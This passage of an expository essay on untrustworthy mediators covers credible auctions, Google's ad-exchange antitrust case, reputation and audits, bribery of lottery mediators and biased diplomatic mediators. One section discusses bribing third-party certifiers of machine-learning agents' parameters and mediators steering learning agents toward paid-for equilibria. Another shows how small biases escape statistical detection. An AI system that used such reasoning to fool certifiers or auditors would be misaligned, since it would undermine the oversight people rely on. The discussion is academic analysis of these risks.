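A mediator that keeps every secret can still break its announced rule. In the prisoner's dilemma, a cheated player would notice, because a player who delegates gets 1, 2 or 3 if the mediator follows its rule, and a payoff of 0 proves that it didn't. In many other settings, the player would see nothing unusual. Economists have studied this problem most closely in auctions, where the operator's gain from cheating is money.

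### The second-price auction

The winner of a second-price auction pays only the second-highest bid, so bidders can safely bid their true values without guessing what others will do. William Vickrey analysed this sealed-bid format in 1961. Suppose a painting is worth 100 to a bidder. If the best rival bid is 70, any bid above 70 wins at a price of 70, so bidding less than 100 saves nothing and risks losing the painting. If the best rival bid is 110, the bidder can win only by paying 110 for something worth 100. Mechanisms that make truthful bidding safe whatever others do are called strategy-proof.

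In a sealed-bid second-price auction, the winner pays the second-highest bid but never sees it. An auctioneer who receives bids of 100 and 70 can charge the winner 99, and the winner can't tell whether anyone bid 99. *Credible Auctions* (Akbarpour and Li, 2020) quotes a Connecticut auctioneer who admitted overcharging an elderly customer who trusted the firm and had mailed in some high bids. The auctioneer charged him his full bid on every lot, even where the second-highest bid was much lower.

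Overcharging the winner works only while bidders don't suspect it. Suppose two bidders have values that are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 100, and both bid truthfully. An honest auctioneer collects 33 on average, and one who charges winners their full bids collects 67. Once the bidders realise that the winner pays the full bid, they do best to bid half their values, and the average falls back to 33. The auctioneer then earns no more than an honest one, and bidders must again guess what their rivals will bid.

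### Innocent explanations

Akbarpour and Li developed a general theory of this weakness. An auctioneer could not misreport bids if all bidders announced them aloud at the same time. But many bidders at large auction houses use discreet signals, telephones or the Internet, and Christie's and Sotheby's may legally call out invented "chandelier" bids to suggest more demand. Akbarpour and Li therefore assume that the auctioneer speaks to each bidder privately by telephone. The auctioneer promises to follow rules about whom to call, what to ask and how to pick the winner and the price, but can lie to each bidder about what the others said.

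Each bidder *i* has a type θ<sub>*i*</sub>, which here is the value they place on the object. Write *S*<sub>0</sub> for the auctioneer's strategy of following the rules and *S<sub>N</sub>* for the bidders' strategies. A bidder's observation, *o<sub>i</sub>*, consists of every message between that bidder and the auctioneer, whether the bidder won, and what the bidder paid. Another strategy Ŝ<sub>0</sub> is a safe deviation if, for every bidder *i* and every combination of types θ<sub>*N*</sub>, there are some types θ̂<sub>−*i*</sub> for the *other* bidders such that

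$$o_i(\hat S_0, S_N, \theta_N) = o_i(S_0, S_N, (\theta_i, \hat\theta_{-i})).$$

The left side is what bidder *i* sees when the auctioneer cheats. The right side is what *i* would have seen from an honest auctioneer if the other bidders had been different people. When the two match, the observation has an innocent explanation. Charging 99 to someone who bid 100 passes this test, and charging 101 fails it. The explanations for different bidders don't have to agree, so the auctioneer can keep the painting and tell each of two bidders that the other won.

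A mechanism is credible if the auctioneer gains nothing, on average, from any safe deviation:

$$S_0 \in \arg\max_{\hat S_0\ \text{safe}} \; \mathbb{E}\left[u_0(\hat S_0, S_N, \theta_N)\right],$$

where *u*<sub>0</sub> is the auctioneer's payoff. This is the same test that mechanism designers have long applied to participants, who should have no profitable lie. Akbarpour and Li apply it to the operator.

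The definition also covers lies told partway through. In another of their examples, a middleman asks a seller for a price, passes it on to a buyer, and takes a 10% commission if the buyer accepts. The middleman can quote the buyer a higher price and keep the difference. Suppose the seller asks for 100 and the buyer's value is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 200. An honest middleman earns 10 half the time, or 5 on average. If the middleman quotes 145 instead, the buyer accepts 27.5% of the time and the middleman keeps 55 from each sale, so the middleman's average income triples to about 15. The seller still gets 90 per sale, but because there are fewer sales, the seller's average income falls from 45 to about 25. The buyer thinks the seller wanted 145, and if the buyer refuses, the seller thinks the buyer wasn't willing to pay 100, so both have an innocent explanation for what happened.

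### Static, strategy-proof or credible

Auctioneers would like to take all the bids at once, let bidders bid truthfully without having to think about strategy, and have their customers' trust. Akbarpour and Li prove that no auction that maximises the seller's expected revenue allows all three. They call an auction static if each bidder acts exactly once, without learning anything about the others, as with sealed bids.

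| Format, with the best minimum price | Static | Strategy-proof | Credible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second-price | Yes | Yes | No |
| First-price (winner pays own bid) | Yes | No | Yes |
| Ascending, or English | No | Yes | Yes |
| Descending, or Dutch | No | No | Yes |

Each of the first three formats is essentially the only optimal auction with its pair of properties, though for the ascending auction this requires some technical conditions. The result assumes that bidders know their own values, which are independent and come from the same distribution, that only the winner pays, and that the auctioneer cares about revenue and has no use for the object. It also assumes that the distribution, with cumulative function *F* and density *f*, is "regular", meaning that θ − (1 − *F*(θ))/*f*(θ) rises with θ. This expression measures how much a bidder with value θ adds to the seller's revenue, after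 allowing for the discount that bidders with higher values can then get. With values spread evenly from 0 to 100, it equals 2θ − 100, so the seller should set a minimum price, called a reserve price, of 50.

The first-price auction is credible because the auctioneer already collects the highest bid. Any safe deviation that sells the object charges the buyer exactly what they bid, so the auctioneer can't earn more by deviating. Vickrey called the format "automatically self-policing". However, bidders must once again guess how far below their values to bid.

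An auctioneer who asks for everyone's full value at once learns too much before setting the price. In a strategy-proof auction, what the winner pays has to depend on the other bidders' values, so an auctioneer who knows all the values can charge the highest price the winner would find believable. Akbarpour and Li show that every credible auction avoids this by ensuring that any bidder who might win without hearing from the auctioneer again already knows what they would pay.

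An ascending auction can make cheating unprofitable for the auctioneer by releasing information slowly. The auctioneer raises the price, and bidders stay in or quit for good. Suppose values are spread evenly from 0 to 100 and the second-last bidder quits at 70. The rules give the object to the remaining bidder for 70. The auctioneer could pretend that the rival is still bidding and push the price up to some *q*, but knows only that the remaining bidder's value is between 70 and 100. That bidder stays in with probability (100 − *q*)/30, so the average revenue is *q*(100 − *q*)/30. This is 70 at *q* = 70 but only 62.5 at *q* = 75, because the auctioneer risks losing the sale. If the rival had quit at 30, pushing the price to 50 would have raised average revenue from 30 to almost 36. Fake bids, known as chandelier bids, can therefore raise revenue below the best reserve price, which is 50 here,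 so an ascending auction is credible only if it starts at that price.

The general proof is by contradiction. A bidder in an ascending auction does best to stay in until the price reaches their value, no matter how the auctioneer cheats. So if some safe deviation raised revenue, the auctioneer could have announced it as the official rule without changing how anyone bids. The original auction would then not have been optimal, contrary to the assumption.

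This is impractical for many sellers. Some online advertising auctions have to finish in milliseconds, which leaves no time for several rounds of bidding. Akbarpour and Li suggest that credibility matters most when bidders are anonymous to one another or want their bids kept private, which are also common reasons for using a mediator. They don't claim that credibility should take priority over speed or simplicity.

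### A seller with a private cost

The case for the first-price auction depends on every bidder knowing what reserve price to expect. *Dynamic Threats to Credible Auctions* (Banchio, Skrzypacz and Yang, 2025) drops this assumption. In its model, the seller has a private cost, which is the lowest price worth selling at. For a homeowner, this might be what staying in the house is worth to them. The best reserve price depends on this cost, so bidders can't tell whether the reserve they hear is the best one for the seller's actual cost.

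Their example has two bidders, each of whom values the object at 1 or 2 with equal probability. The seller's cost is either 0 or 0.7. In the optimal first-price auction, a seller with cost 0 announces a reserve of 1 and accepts bids of 1 or 5/3. A seller with cost 0.7 announces a reserve of 2 and accepts only bids of 2. When the reserve is 1, bidders who value the object at 2 bid 5/3, which gives them a 3/4 chance of gaining 1/3. They are indifferent between this and bidding 1, which would give them a 1/4 chance of gaining 1.

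Suppose the seller's cost is 0 and the first bidder, told that the reserve is 1, bids 5/3. If the seller follows the rules with the second bidder too, the object sells for 5/3 whatever that bidder does. But the seller can tell the second bidder that the reserve is 2. Half the time the second bidder pays 2, and otherwise the seller still has the first bid, so the average is

$$\tfrac12 \times \tfrac53 + \tfrac12 \times 2 = \tfrac{11}{6} > \tfrac53.$$

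Neither bidder can tell that the seller lied, because each has heard a reserve that an honest seller might have announced. Even if the first bidder offers only 1, the lie raises the seller's average earnings from 4/3 to 3/2. Overall, a seller with cost 0 earns about 1.67 by cheating and 1.5 by playing fair.

Again, the profit lasts only while bidders believe the seller. If the first bidder expects their bid to become the second bidder's reserve, they bid less, and the seller ends up worse off than if honesty had been enforceable. In this example, the seller could avoid the problem by fixing the reserve at 2 whatever the cost, which earns a zero-cost seller the same 1.5 and leaves nothing to lie about. Banchio and colleagues acknowledge this and show that it works only because the example has just two possible values. When values and costs can fall anywhere in a range, the best reserve always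 varies with the cost, and the seller can profit from cheating with probability 1.

In the proof, the seller cheats only on the last bidder. If someone has already bid above the reserve, the seller raises the last bidder's reserve to match that bid, and otherwise lowers it slightly. The last bidder doesn't know that the others have dropped out, so bids as if competition were still strong. The descending auction fails for a similar reason. With a cost of 0.7 and enough bidders, a seller who has found no buyer at 2 can tell the last bidder that the reserve is 1. A bidder who values the object at 2 then offers at least 1.8, and the seller's expected profit rises from 0.65 to at least 0.7.

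Banchio and colleagues also prove that no static auction is both optimal and credible when the seller's cost is private. In the symmetric auctions that remain credible and charge only winners, the permitted bids are the same whatever the cost, and the seller may refuse to sell if the best bid is too low. These limits need not reduce the seller's earnings much. In one example, there are two bidders, whose values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the seller's cost is 0 or 0.5. A first-price auction with a fixed minimum bid earns 0.246 on average. Also allowing a bid of 0.5, which only the low-cost seller accepts, raises this to 0.263. A seller whom bidders fully trusted would earn about 0.266.

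The seller can get the full amount in two ways. One is a public announcement. If the seller publishes the reserve before contacting anyone, the seller can't tell the two bidders different figures. Publishing only the deadline also works, as when a house seller says all offers are due on Sunday at noon, because the seller then has no bids yet when telling each bidder the reserve. Revealing every bid afterwards, as the US and Canadian spectrum auctions do, can make even a second-price auction credible, unless the auctioneer can invent bidders. But some sellers want to hide that they are selling, and some bidders don't want rivals to know what they offered.

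An announcement also doesn't prevent deals made beforehand. In the example above, a seller with cost 0 could approach the first bidder early and propose a private bid of 1.48. The seller would then announce a reserve of 2 and, if the second bidder didn't meet it, quietly sell to the first bidder at 1.48. A first bidder who values the object at 2 expects to gain 0.26 from this deal, compared with 0.25 in the honest auction, and the seller averages 1.74 instead of 1.67. The deal is close to a bribe, and it leaves the second bidder worse off.

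The other way is the ascending auction, which withstands both the lies and this kind of side deal, even when run by telephone. In a first-price auction the seller can't return to the first bidder for a better offer, so the seller can use that bid only to pressure the second bidder. In an ascending auction the seller can go back, so once the first bidder has accepted a price, it is most profitable to ask the second to beat it and then return to the first, which the rules already require.

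### Google's advertising exchange

When someone opens a web page, software often auctions the advertising space before the page finishes loading. Google runs several parts of this market. Its ad server (DFP) manages the space for publishers, its exchange (AdX) holds auctions, and its AdWords tool bids for advertisers. In a sense, Google is the telephone auctioneer of the theory, since publishers and advertisers see little of what happens between them.

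The accusation by Texas and other states about personal minimum prices based on advertisers' past bids fits the theory best. An advertiser who bids $5.00 and pays $4.50 can't tell whether the $4.50 was a rival's bid, a minimum that applied to everyone, or a figure calculated from the advertiser's own past bids. If the exchange had promised an ordinary second-price auction, the personal minimum would be a safe deviation. Akbarpour and Li quote a similar allegation from the trade publication Digiday, which reported in 2017 that some online auctioneers were raising minimum prices after bids came in. Both are allegations, but they show that the opportunity existed and that people in the industry worried about it.

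In April 2025, federal judge Leonie Brinkema ruled that Google had illegally monopolised the markets for ad exchanges and for publishers' ad servers, according to Simpson Thacher's memo *District Court Rules Google Is a Monopolist in Ad Tech* (2025). She rejected some of the government's other claims (Lima-Strong, *Key Excerpts*, 2025). The monopoly finding doesn't settle the separate question of whether an exchange secretly broke its own pricing rule.

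The ruling did cover some of the auction's terms. The trade publication The Current describes two. First Look required publishers using Google's ad server to offer AdX a right of first refusal on their space. Last Look let AdX see the winning price from the auctions that publishers held among other exchanges, and then outbid it. If the best outside offer is $2.00 and an AdX advertiser is willing to pay $3.00, AdX can win with $2.01. Without Last Look, it might have had to bid $2.50 to be safe. Publishers had to accept First Look as a condition, so that policy, at least, was hardly a hidden breach. Montoya (2026), in *A Deep Dive into the Antitrust Remedies*, writes that the court found these policies had disadvantaged competitors and helped Google overcharge publishers.

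An auctioneer that wants the highest price has no incentive to break the rules of a first-price auction. But as Last Look shows, an operator that owns one of the bidders may prefer that bidder to win at a low price, which gives the operator a reason to show it the other bids. Akbarpour and Li's definition allows for such motives, because *u*<sub>0</sub> can be any payoff, but their theorems about particular formats assume that the auctioneer wants revenue from the sale.

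The government asked the court to make Google sell both AdX and DFP. In September 2026 Brinkema refused, calling a sale "neither realistic nor needed", as TechSpot's *A judge ruled Google broke antitrust law* reports. *DOJ loses AdX divestiture bid as Brinkema accepts behavioral remedies* (Rijo, 2026) reports that she also declined to order Google to publish the code that decides which ad wins. Google must instead connect its products to rivals' on equal terms, share data and stop favouring itself in bidding. It also agreed to disclose how its auctions work, according to the Department of Justice (2026). Montoya writes that a court-appointed monitor and a technical committee will oversee compliance for six years, rather than the fifteen the government wanted.

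A sale would have changed what the operator gains from cheating, because an ad server whose owner has no exchange has no reason to favour one. The court's remedies leave most of the motive in place and try to make cheating harder to hide. The monitor's access to the records matters more than disclosure of the rules, because an advertiser who knows the rules still cannot see the other bids in a given auction. The government argued that Google had replaced each policy it withdrew with a new one to the same effect. Montoya, who favoured a breakup, criticises the judge for giving that argument little weight. Constantin (2026), in *A US court says Google keeps its ad exchange*, notes that the European Commission had taken the view that only a sale of part of the business would fix the same conduct. The Justice Department said in September that it was still considering its options, which Law360,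 in *DOJ Touts 'Substantial' Ad Tech Fix, Leaves Room For Appeal*, interpreted as keeping an appeal open.

### Reputation, comparing notes and audits

Vickrey suggested having a third party with no stake in the result run the second-price auction. Such parties are hard to hire. Christie's, Sotheby's and eBay all take a share of the sale price because a commission rewards the effort of running an auction well, but it also rewards exaggerating the second-highest bid.

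A common reply is that an operator with customers to lose will behave. Akbarpour and Li answer that this depends on how much the operator cares about future business and how often customers detect cheating. A simple model shows how the two combine. Suppose an honest operator earns π per sale and cheating adds *g*. Customers discover each act of cheating with probability *d*, and then they all leave for good. The operator values a profit one sale in the future at δ times a profit today. Cheating every time is better than never cheating if

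$$\frac{g}{\pi} > \frac{\delta d}{1-\delta}.$$

For a platform that sells constantly, δ might be 0.999. Even if customers catch only 1% of its cheating, the cheating is worthwhile only if it adds ten times the platform's honest profit. For an auction house that holds one important sale a year, with δ at 0.9 and the same detection rate, adding 9% is enough. A government that sells a state company once has no future sales to protect. If *d* is zero, cheating is profitable at any δ. No bidder can detect a safe deviation from a single auction, so reputation deters it only if bidders can find evidence across many auctions.

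Advertisers can sometimes detect an operator who uses their own bids to set the price. An advertiser could bid $1 for some slots and $2 for otherwise similar ones. In an honest second-price auction, the advertiser would pay less than $1 equally often with either bid, because this happens whenever the best rival bid is below $1. If wins below $1 are rarer at the higher bid, the price depends on the advertiser's own bid. The test requires many similar auctions and a stable market, and an operator who cheats only occasionally is harder to catch.

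Akbarpour and Li extend their definition to groups of bidders who share information after the auction, so that a single innocent explanation must fit everything the group observed. How much this helps depends on the lie. In the private-cost example, the two bidders would discover that the seller had quoted them different reserves if they talked to each other. A buyer and seller who talked would likewise discover the middleman's markup. But the second-price auction becomes credible only if every bidder joins the group. If the bids are 100, 70 and 60, the first and third bidders can share everything they know and still not rule out that the second bidder bid 99.

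Rival bidders may not want to compare their bids. A mobile phone company doesn't want its competitors to know how much it values a band of spectrum, and the authorities in Ireland, the Netherlands, Austria and Switzerland did not disclose losing bids even after recent spectrum auctions. Many procurement auctions also forbid bidders to confer, because bidders who can compare bids can also collude.

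An auditor can see all the bids without showing them to competitors. If the auditor is competent and the records are complete, this works as well as having every bidder in the group. But the auditor may depend on information from the people it oversees, as ITG's compliance department did when it relied on what the executive in charge of the secret trading desk told it. A bid of 99 that the auctioneer made up looks the same in a ledger as a real one, so the auditor has to contact the bidders and confirm that they exist and bid what the ledger shows. The auditor also learns everyone's secrets and could misuse them. Cryptographic proofs can replace part of the auditor's work, though Akbarpour and Li point out that they are costly to set up and that bidders still have to be persuaded they work.

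Some operators may be more honest than others, or have more to lose. Li (2026), in *Hidden Commitment Power is Powerless*, asks whether this helps them if their customers can't see it. In Li's main example, a borrower offers an interest rate, an investor decides how much to lend, and the borrower then either repays or defaults and forfeits an endowment, such as a property. A borrower who is known to have an endowment of 0.39 can credibly promise 30% interest on a loan of 0.3, for a profit of 0.21. One who is known to have 0.75 or more can promise 50% on a loan of 0.5, for a profit of 0.25. If the investor knows only that the borrower could be either type, both types make a profit of 0.21.

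The richer borrower can't stand out with a better offer, because the poorer one would copy any offer that attracted a larger loan, and then default. The two also can't share a contract that only the richer one would repay. The investor, fearing default, would lend cautiously under such a contract. The richer borrower could then offer a slightly lower rate, which would bring in a slightly smaller loan if the investor were sure of repayment. A borrower planning to default would only lose by making this offer, because the loan would be smaller and they wouldn't pay the interest anyway. The investor should therefore conclude that the offer comes from a borrower who will repay, so the shared contract can't last. This reasoning relies on the Intuitive Criterion, a standard assumption that people don't attribute a surprising offer to someone who could only lose by making it. The only contracts that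 remain are those that even the least committed borrower would honour.

Disclosure therefore helps only if it rules out the worst case. When a rating agency sorts borrowers into bands, every borrower in a band gets the terms that suit the band's weakest member. This applies to auction operators only by analogy, because a bidder can't see a safe deviation the way Li's investor can see a default. Li's model also has a single transaction, and earlier work on repeated relationships reached the opposite conclusion about private information. If the result carries over, licensing would help honest operators only if it turned away the least trustworthy applicants.

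## Bribery and bias in choosing among outcomes

In many games, the rules allow several stable outcomes that favour different players, and a mediator has to pick one, often by lottery. Players can bribe whoever runs the lottery to choose the outcome they prefer. Unlike a dishonest auctioneer who charges a price that the rules don't allow, the mediator can take the bribe without recommending a forbidden outcome.

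### The stop-light game

Two drivers approach a crossing from different directions. Each can go fast, proceed with caution or stop. Skyrms (2023), in *Quasi-Conventions*, gives the payoffs below. Each number is what the row driver gets. The game is symmetric, so the column driver gets the same when the roles are reversed:

| Row's action | Column goes fast | Column is cautious | Column stops |
|---|---|---|---|
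| **Go fast** | 0 | 3 | 7 |
| **Be cautious** | 1 | 2.1 | 6 |
| **Stop** | 2 | 2 | 4 |

If one driver goes fast, the other does best to stop, and if one stops, the other does best to go fast. The game therefore has two stable outcomes, and each driver prefers the one in which they go first. A traffic light chooses between them and occasionally shows one driver a yellow light:

| Row's signal | Column's signal | Probability | Row gets | Column gets |
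|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | Stop | 1/3 | 7 | 2 |
| Stop | Fast | 1/3 | 2 | 7 |
| Caution | Stop | 1/6 | 6 | 2 |
| Stop | Caution | 1/6 | 2 | 6 |

A row driver who obeys the light averages 7/3 + 2/3 + 6/6 + 2/6, or about 4.33, and so does column. If row ignores the light while column obeys it, column stops half the time, goes fast a third of the time and is cautious a sixth of the time. Row would then average 4 by always going fast, 3.68 by always being cautious and 3 by always stopping, so obeying is better.

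This makes the light a coarse correlated equilibrium, which is a lottery that no agent would want to swap for a fixed action before the draw. If the lottery picks the combination of actions *a* with probability π(*a*), the condition is that for every agent *i* and every action *b*,

$$\sum_a \pi(a)\,u_i(a) \;\ge\; \sum_a \pi(a)\,u_i(b, a_{-i}).$$

The light isn't an ordinary correlated equilibrium, because a row driver who sees yellow knows the column driver is stopping and can get 7 instead of 6 by speeding up. Drivers who want this lottery have to bind themselves before the draw. Skyrms compares this to hiring an arbitrator, who makes the decision, rather than a mediator, who only recommends one.

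The drivers gain nothing from being bound in this game, because a fair coin toss between the two stable outcomes would give each an average of 4.5 and they would obey it willingly. Binding matters in another of Skyrms's examples, in which two people toss a coin to decide who pays for a shared project. The loser gets 0 and the winner 3, and this total of 3 is more than the 2 that the pair can get from any correlated equilibrium, but the loser would rather pay only half of what they promised. People may be reluctant to bind themselves like this. Skyrms describes a laboratory experiment by Georgalos, Ray and SenGupta in which subjects could hand their decision to a computer running a lottery of this kind. The lottery had better average payoffs than the game's Nash equilibrium, but a large majority chose for themselves and played the Nash equilibrium.

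### The price of going first

A row driver who always went first would get 7 instead of 4.33, and so would pay the mediator up to 2.67 per draw to arrange this. Sun and colleagues use the game to show how agents might corrupt a mediator, and put the mediator's profit at "about 2", somewhat below what the payoffs allow.

The bribe cuts column's payoff from 4.33 to 2, and column can do little about it even after finding out. Row is going fast, so stopping is still column's best choice. The corrupt outcome is itself an equilibrium, so column gains nothing by leaving the mediator, whereas in the prisoner's dilemma a client does better to leave if the mediator betrays it more than half the time.

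Column could make a counter-offer. If the mediator sells the draw, each driver gets 7 for going first or 2 for going second, so each will pay up to 5 to go first. If they bid against each other until one gives up, the winner pays about 5 and ends up with 2, the same as the loser. Without the light, the game has a symmetric equilibrium in which each driver picks an action at random and averages about 2.46. A mediator that takes bids from both sides can therefore leave both worse off than having no mediator.

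### Detecting a small bias

A mediator can always corrupt a single draw safely, because an honest light could have produced the same result. But always sending the row player first would soon look suspicious, since an honest light would do so three times in a row with probability only 1/27. A more careful mediator would shift the odds slightly to avoid detection.

Suppose the mediator raises the probability of "row fast, column stop" from 0.333 to 0.433 and lowers that of "row stop, column fast" from 0.333 to 0.233. In a tenth of all draws, row now gets 7 instead of 2. Row gains 0.5 per draw on average, and column loses the same amount.

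Column can look for this by counting how often row gets the fast signal. A conventional statistical test accepts a 5% risk of accusing an honest light and aims for an 80% chance of catching a biased one. If the honest probability is *p*<sub>0</sub> and the biased one is *p*<sub>1</sub>, the number of draws it needs is about

$$n = \left(\frac{1.96\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)} + 0.84\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}}{p_1 - p_0}\right)^2 = \left(\frac{0.924 + 0.417}{0.1}\right)^2 \approx 180.$$

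For someone who crosses once a day, that is six months. Column can reduce it to about 130 draws by also counting their own missing fast signals. Smaller biases are much harder to find:

| Probability shifted | Row's gain per draw | Draws needed | Row's total gain by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.50 | 180 | 90 |
| 0.05 | 0.25 | 710 | 178 |
| 0.01 | 0.05 | 17,500 | 875 |

Halving the bias halves the gain per draw but roughly quadruples the number of draws needed to detect cheating, so a cheat who uses a smaller bias gains more in total before the test is likely to expose the bias.

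Even these figures are optimistic for the victim, because they assume that column knows the announced probabilities, records every draw and always meets the same rival. If the mediator sold priority to a different driver each day, no victim would collect enough evidence, and an auditor who pooled everyone's records would still need to know who had paid. Even with proof of the bias, column would do better to keep obeying the light. With a tenth of the probability shifted, column averages 3.83 by obeying the light and at most 3.30 by ignoring it.

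### Certifying and training other agents

Sun and colleagues argue from incentives that similar opportunities for bribery exist in machine learning. They report no case of anyone paying such a bribe.

Some algorithms learn to cooperate by examining other agents' parameters, the numbers that determine how a trained agent behaves. A company may not want to show these to a competitor, so a third party might inspect them and certify what it found. An agent could then bribe the certifier to vouch for parameters that the agent doesn't run. Sun and colleagues call the resulting profit risk-free because no single agent could prove the cheating.

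The risk from a dishonest certifier probably depends on whether the agents' behaviour would expose the lie. If a certifier vouches that an agent will cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma, the agent's first defection is evidence against the certificate. But suppose a certifier in the stop-light game falsely reports that row's car always goes fast. Column's car learns to stop, which makes going fast row's best choice. The report then becomes true, and column sees nothing at the crossing that contradicts it. Agents who distrust certifiers could instead predict their rivals' actions from past behaviour, though Sun and colleagues expect this to sacrifice some of the gains from coordination. Publicly verifiable proofs of computation would also avoid relying on the certifier's word.

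Joint training is the other opportunity for bribery. Developers often train a group of agents together and then let them act separately. If the agents could settle into several equilibria, whoever runs the training can influence which one they learn, and might accept money to favour one.

Other research, which doesn't involve bribes, shows that this kind of steering is feasible and can be cheap. *Steering No-Regret Learners to a Desired Equilibrium* (Zhang, Farina and colleagues, 2023) studies a mediator that watches agents play the same game many times and promises them payments for certain actions. The only assumption about the agents is that they have "no regret", meaning that in the long run each does about as well as it would have with the best single strategy in hindsight.

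In the stop-light game, for example, the mediator can make row go first by promising row slightly more than 2 for going fast whenever column also goes fast. It promises column slightly more than 1 for stopping when row is cautious, and slightly more than 3 for stopping when row stops. Going fast is then row's best action whatever column does, and stopping is column's best action whatever row does. Once both have learned this, row goes fast, column stops, and the mediator owes nothing.

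Zhang and colleagues prove that a mediator can steer learners to any chosen equilibrium in which nobody randomises, in any game where the players act once and simultaneously. When the game is repeated for *T* rounds, the average payment per round shrinks in proportion to *T*<sup>−1/4</sup>, so sixteen times as many rounds halve it. The total payment must still grow with *T*, so no fixed budget is enough for every length of play. In one illustration, learners who began at three of the four starting points shown ended up in the worse of two equilibria, and small payments redirected them to the better one.

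A mediator that can steer agents towards good outcomes could just as well steer them towards an outcome that someone has paid for. *Learning and Steering in Incomplete-Information Games* (Yorulmaz and Başar, 2026) shows that the mediator doesn't have to know the agents' payoffs in advance. It varies the payment for an action and watches when an agent starts choosing it, which reveals how much the agent prefers the alternatives. It then steers the agents towards the equilibrium that is best for the mediator itself. Its average payments fall towards zero, but the theoretical bound on them halves only when the number of rounds grows 256-fold. These steering results concern agents that keep learning from the payments over many rounds, so they are weak evidence about an agent that meets the mediator once or has stopped learning.

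### When bias makes a mediator more believable

Kydd (2003), in *Which Side Are You On?*, argues that a mediator's neutrality, which diplomats usually regard as an asset, can be a liability because a neutral mediator who only wants peace has a reason to lie.

Kydd's illustrative values show why. A government holds 60% of a disputed territory, and a rival might attack. If they fight, the government expects to end up with 40% of the territory and to suffer costs worth another 30%. The government doesn't know the rival's cost of fighting, which could be anything from 0 to 40%. A resolute rival, one whose cost is below 20%, would rather fight than accept the present division. The mediator has a report, correct 60% of the time, on whether the rival is resolute or weak.

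A government makes a modest offer and keeps 50% of the territory if it believes a report that its rival is weak, but keeps only about 42% if it believes a report that the rival is resolute. When the mediator receives a report of weakness and passes it on, the chance of war is 20%. If the mediator instead claims that the rival is resolute, the government concedes more and the chance falls to about 3%. A mediator who cares only about peace will therefore always claim that the rival is resolute, and the government will learn to ignore the claim.

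A mediator who also wants the government to keep its territory has a reason to say so when the rival is weak, so the government can believe its warnings when the rival is strong. If the mediator would lose as much from war as the government would, it will be honest only if it cares between 0.78 and 1.38 times as much about the government's share as the government does. A mediator with a stronger bias would hide a real threat to keep the government from making a concession.

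Kydd applies this to two cases. In 1982 the US Secretary of State, Alexander Haig, sent an envoy to tell Argentina's ruler that Britain would fight for the Falkland Islands. The warning was true, but Haig sympathised with Britain and the Argentines didn't believe it. In 1999 Russia, which was friendly to Serbia, warned Slobodan Milošević to take the threat of a NATO ground invasion seriously, and he accepted NATO's terms. The cases fit the theory, but Haig wasn't neutral, so his failure shows only that bias towards the other side is harmful. Kydd also cites a dissenting account in which Russia's interests had moved away from Milošević's by 1999 and the invasion threat mattered little.

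Kydd's conclusion fits a diplomat with a stake in the outcome better than a program that others can check. His mediator only provides information about one side's willingness to fight. It gets this information from its own sources, such as intelligence services, because the parties would bluff to a mediator as they do to each other. It loses something if talks fail, and the listener knows which side it favours. Above all, it can't bind itself to a rule for what to report. Kydd rejects game theory's rule-bound mediators as unrealistic for diplomacy because they must sometimes allow a preventable conflict to keep the parties honest.

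*Biased Mediators in Conflict Resolution* (Salamanca, 2023) models a mediator who can commit to a rule for making recommendations. One party has information the other needs for a decision. The informed party reports privately to the mediator, who gives the decision-maker a deliberately imprecise recommendation, so that the informed party has less to fear from being honest. A biased mediator commits to the rule that best serves one side. In most cases the bias does not change the result. Where it does, a mediator who favours the decision-maker can help, while one who favours the informed party passes on no information, because disclosure would hurt that party. Like Kydd's model, this one supports bias only towards the party who has to act on the advice.

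The evidence from real conflicts is mixed. Salamanca cites Svensson's statistical study of civil wars, which found that mediators biased towards the government were effective and those biased towards rebels had no significant effect. Beber (2012), in *International Mediation, Selection Effects, and the Question of Bias*, argues that biased mediators are relatively ineffective, and that the third parties most likely to settle a dispute are unlikely to volunteer. If so, the mediators whom researchers observe are unrepresentative of those who could have served. Menninga (2024), in *Bias and balance in civil war mediation*, finds that peace is more likely when several mediators take part and their biases cover both sides. According to Salamanca, Rauchhaus's model closely resembles Kydd's but favours impartial mediators, and Kydd attributes the disagreement to their different definitions of bias.

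Kydd's case for bias doesn't extend to secret bribes, because his mediator is credible only while the listener knows its real interests. Suppose a mediator shares the government's preferences exactly and has a report that the rival is weak. In Kydd's example, this mediator would lose only 0.014 by lying, where the whole territory is worth 1. A weak rival would gain 0.083 from the lie, so it could pay even this mediator several times what the mediator would lose.

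## False reports, false identities and collusion by the agents served

Even a mediator that keeps every secret, follows its rule and refuses bribes has to rely on its clients for information. Those clients may lie about themselves, sign up under several names or collude against everyone else.

### Lying and then disobeying

Even if a mediator's rule makes honest clients want to obey and gives obedient clients no reason to lie, a client may still gain by lying and then ignoring the resulting recommendation. Game theorists call this a double deviation.

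Consider two firms that use the same pricing service. Each firm's cost per unit is either 0 or 15, with equal probability, and only the firm itself knows which. A firm that charges *a* while its rival charges *b* sells 12 − *a*/2 + *b*/4 units. The service asks both firms for their costs and recommends prices that are best replies to each other if the reports are true:

| | Rival reports 0 | Rival reports 15 |
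|---|---|---|
| **Firm reports 0** | 16 | 18 |
| **Firm reports 15** | 24 | 26 |

If the rival is honest and obedient, a firm whose cost is really 0 makes these profits:

| What the firm does | Rival's cost is 0 | Rival's cost is 15 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports 0 and obeys | 128 | 162 | 145 |
| Reports 15 and obeys | 108 | 143 | 125.5 |
| Reports 15 and charges 7.5 less than recommended | 136.1 | 171.1 | 153.6 |

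An honest firm can't gain by disobeying, since each recommended price is already its best reply. A firm that lies and then obeys loses money because it charges too much. But the lie also makes the service recommend a price 2 higher to the rival, and the lying firm can profit from this by ignoring its own recommendation and charging the price that suits its real cost. A designer who tested lying and disobedience separately would have found neither profitable. The sociable player who claimed to be unsociable and then did the opposite of what the mediator advised also combined a lie with disobedience.

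### What the revelation principle promises

The revelation principle, a standard result in mechanism design, seems to remove the problem of false reports. If agents can reach an outcome in equilibrium by exchanging messages, even dishonest ones, a mediator can reach the same outcome with a rule under which they report truthfully and obey. The mediator asks each agent for the truth, works out what that agent would have said and done in the original equilibrium, and recommends accordingly. An agent who could gain by lying to this mediator could also have gained by behaving differently in the original equilibrium, which is impossible because no agent can gain by deviating from an equilibrium.

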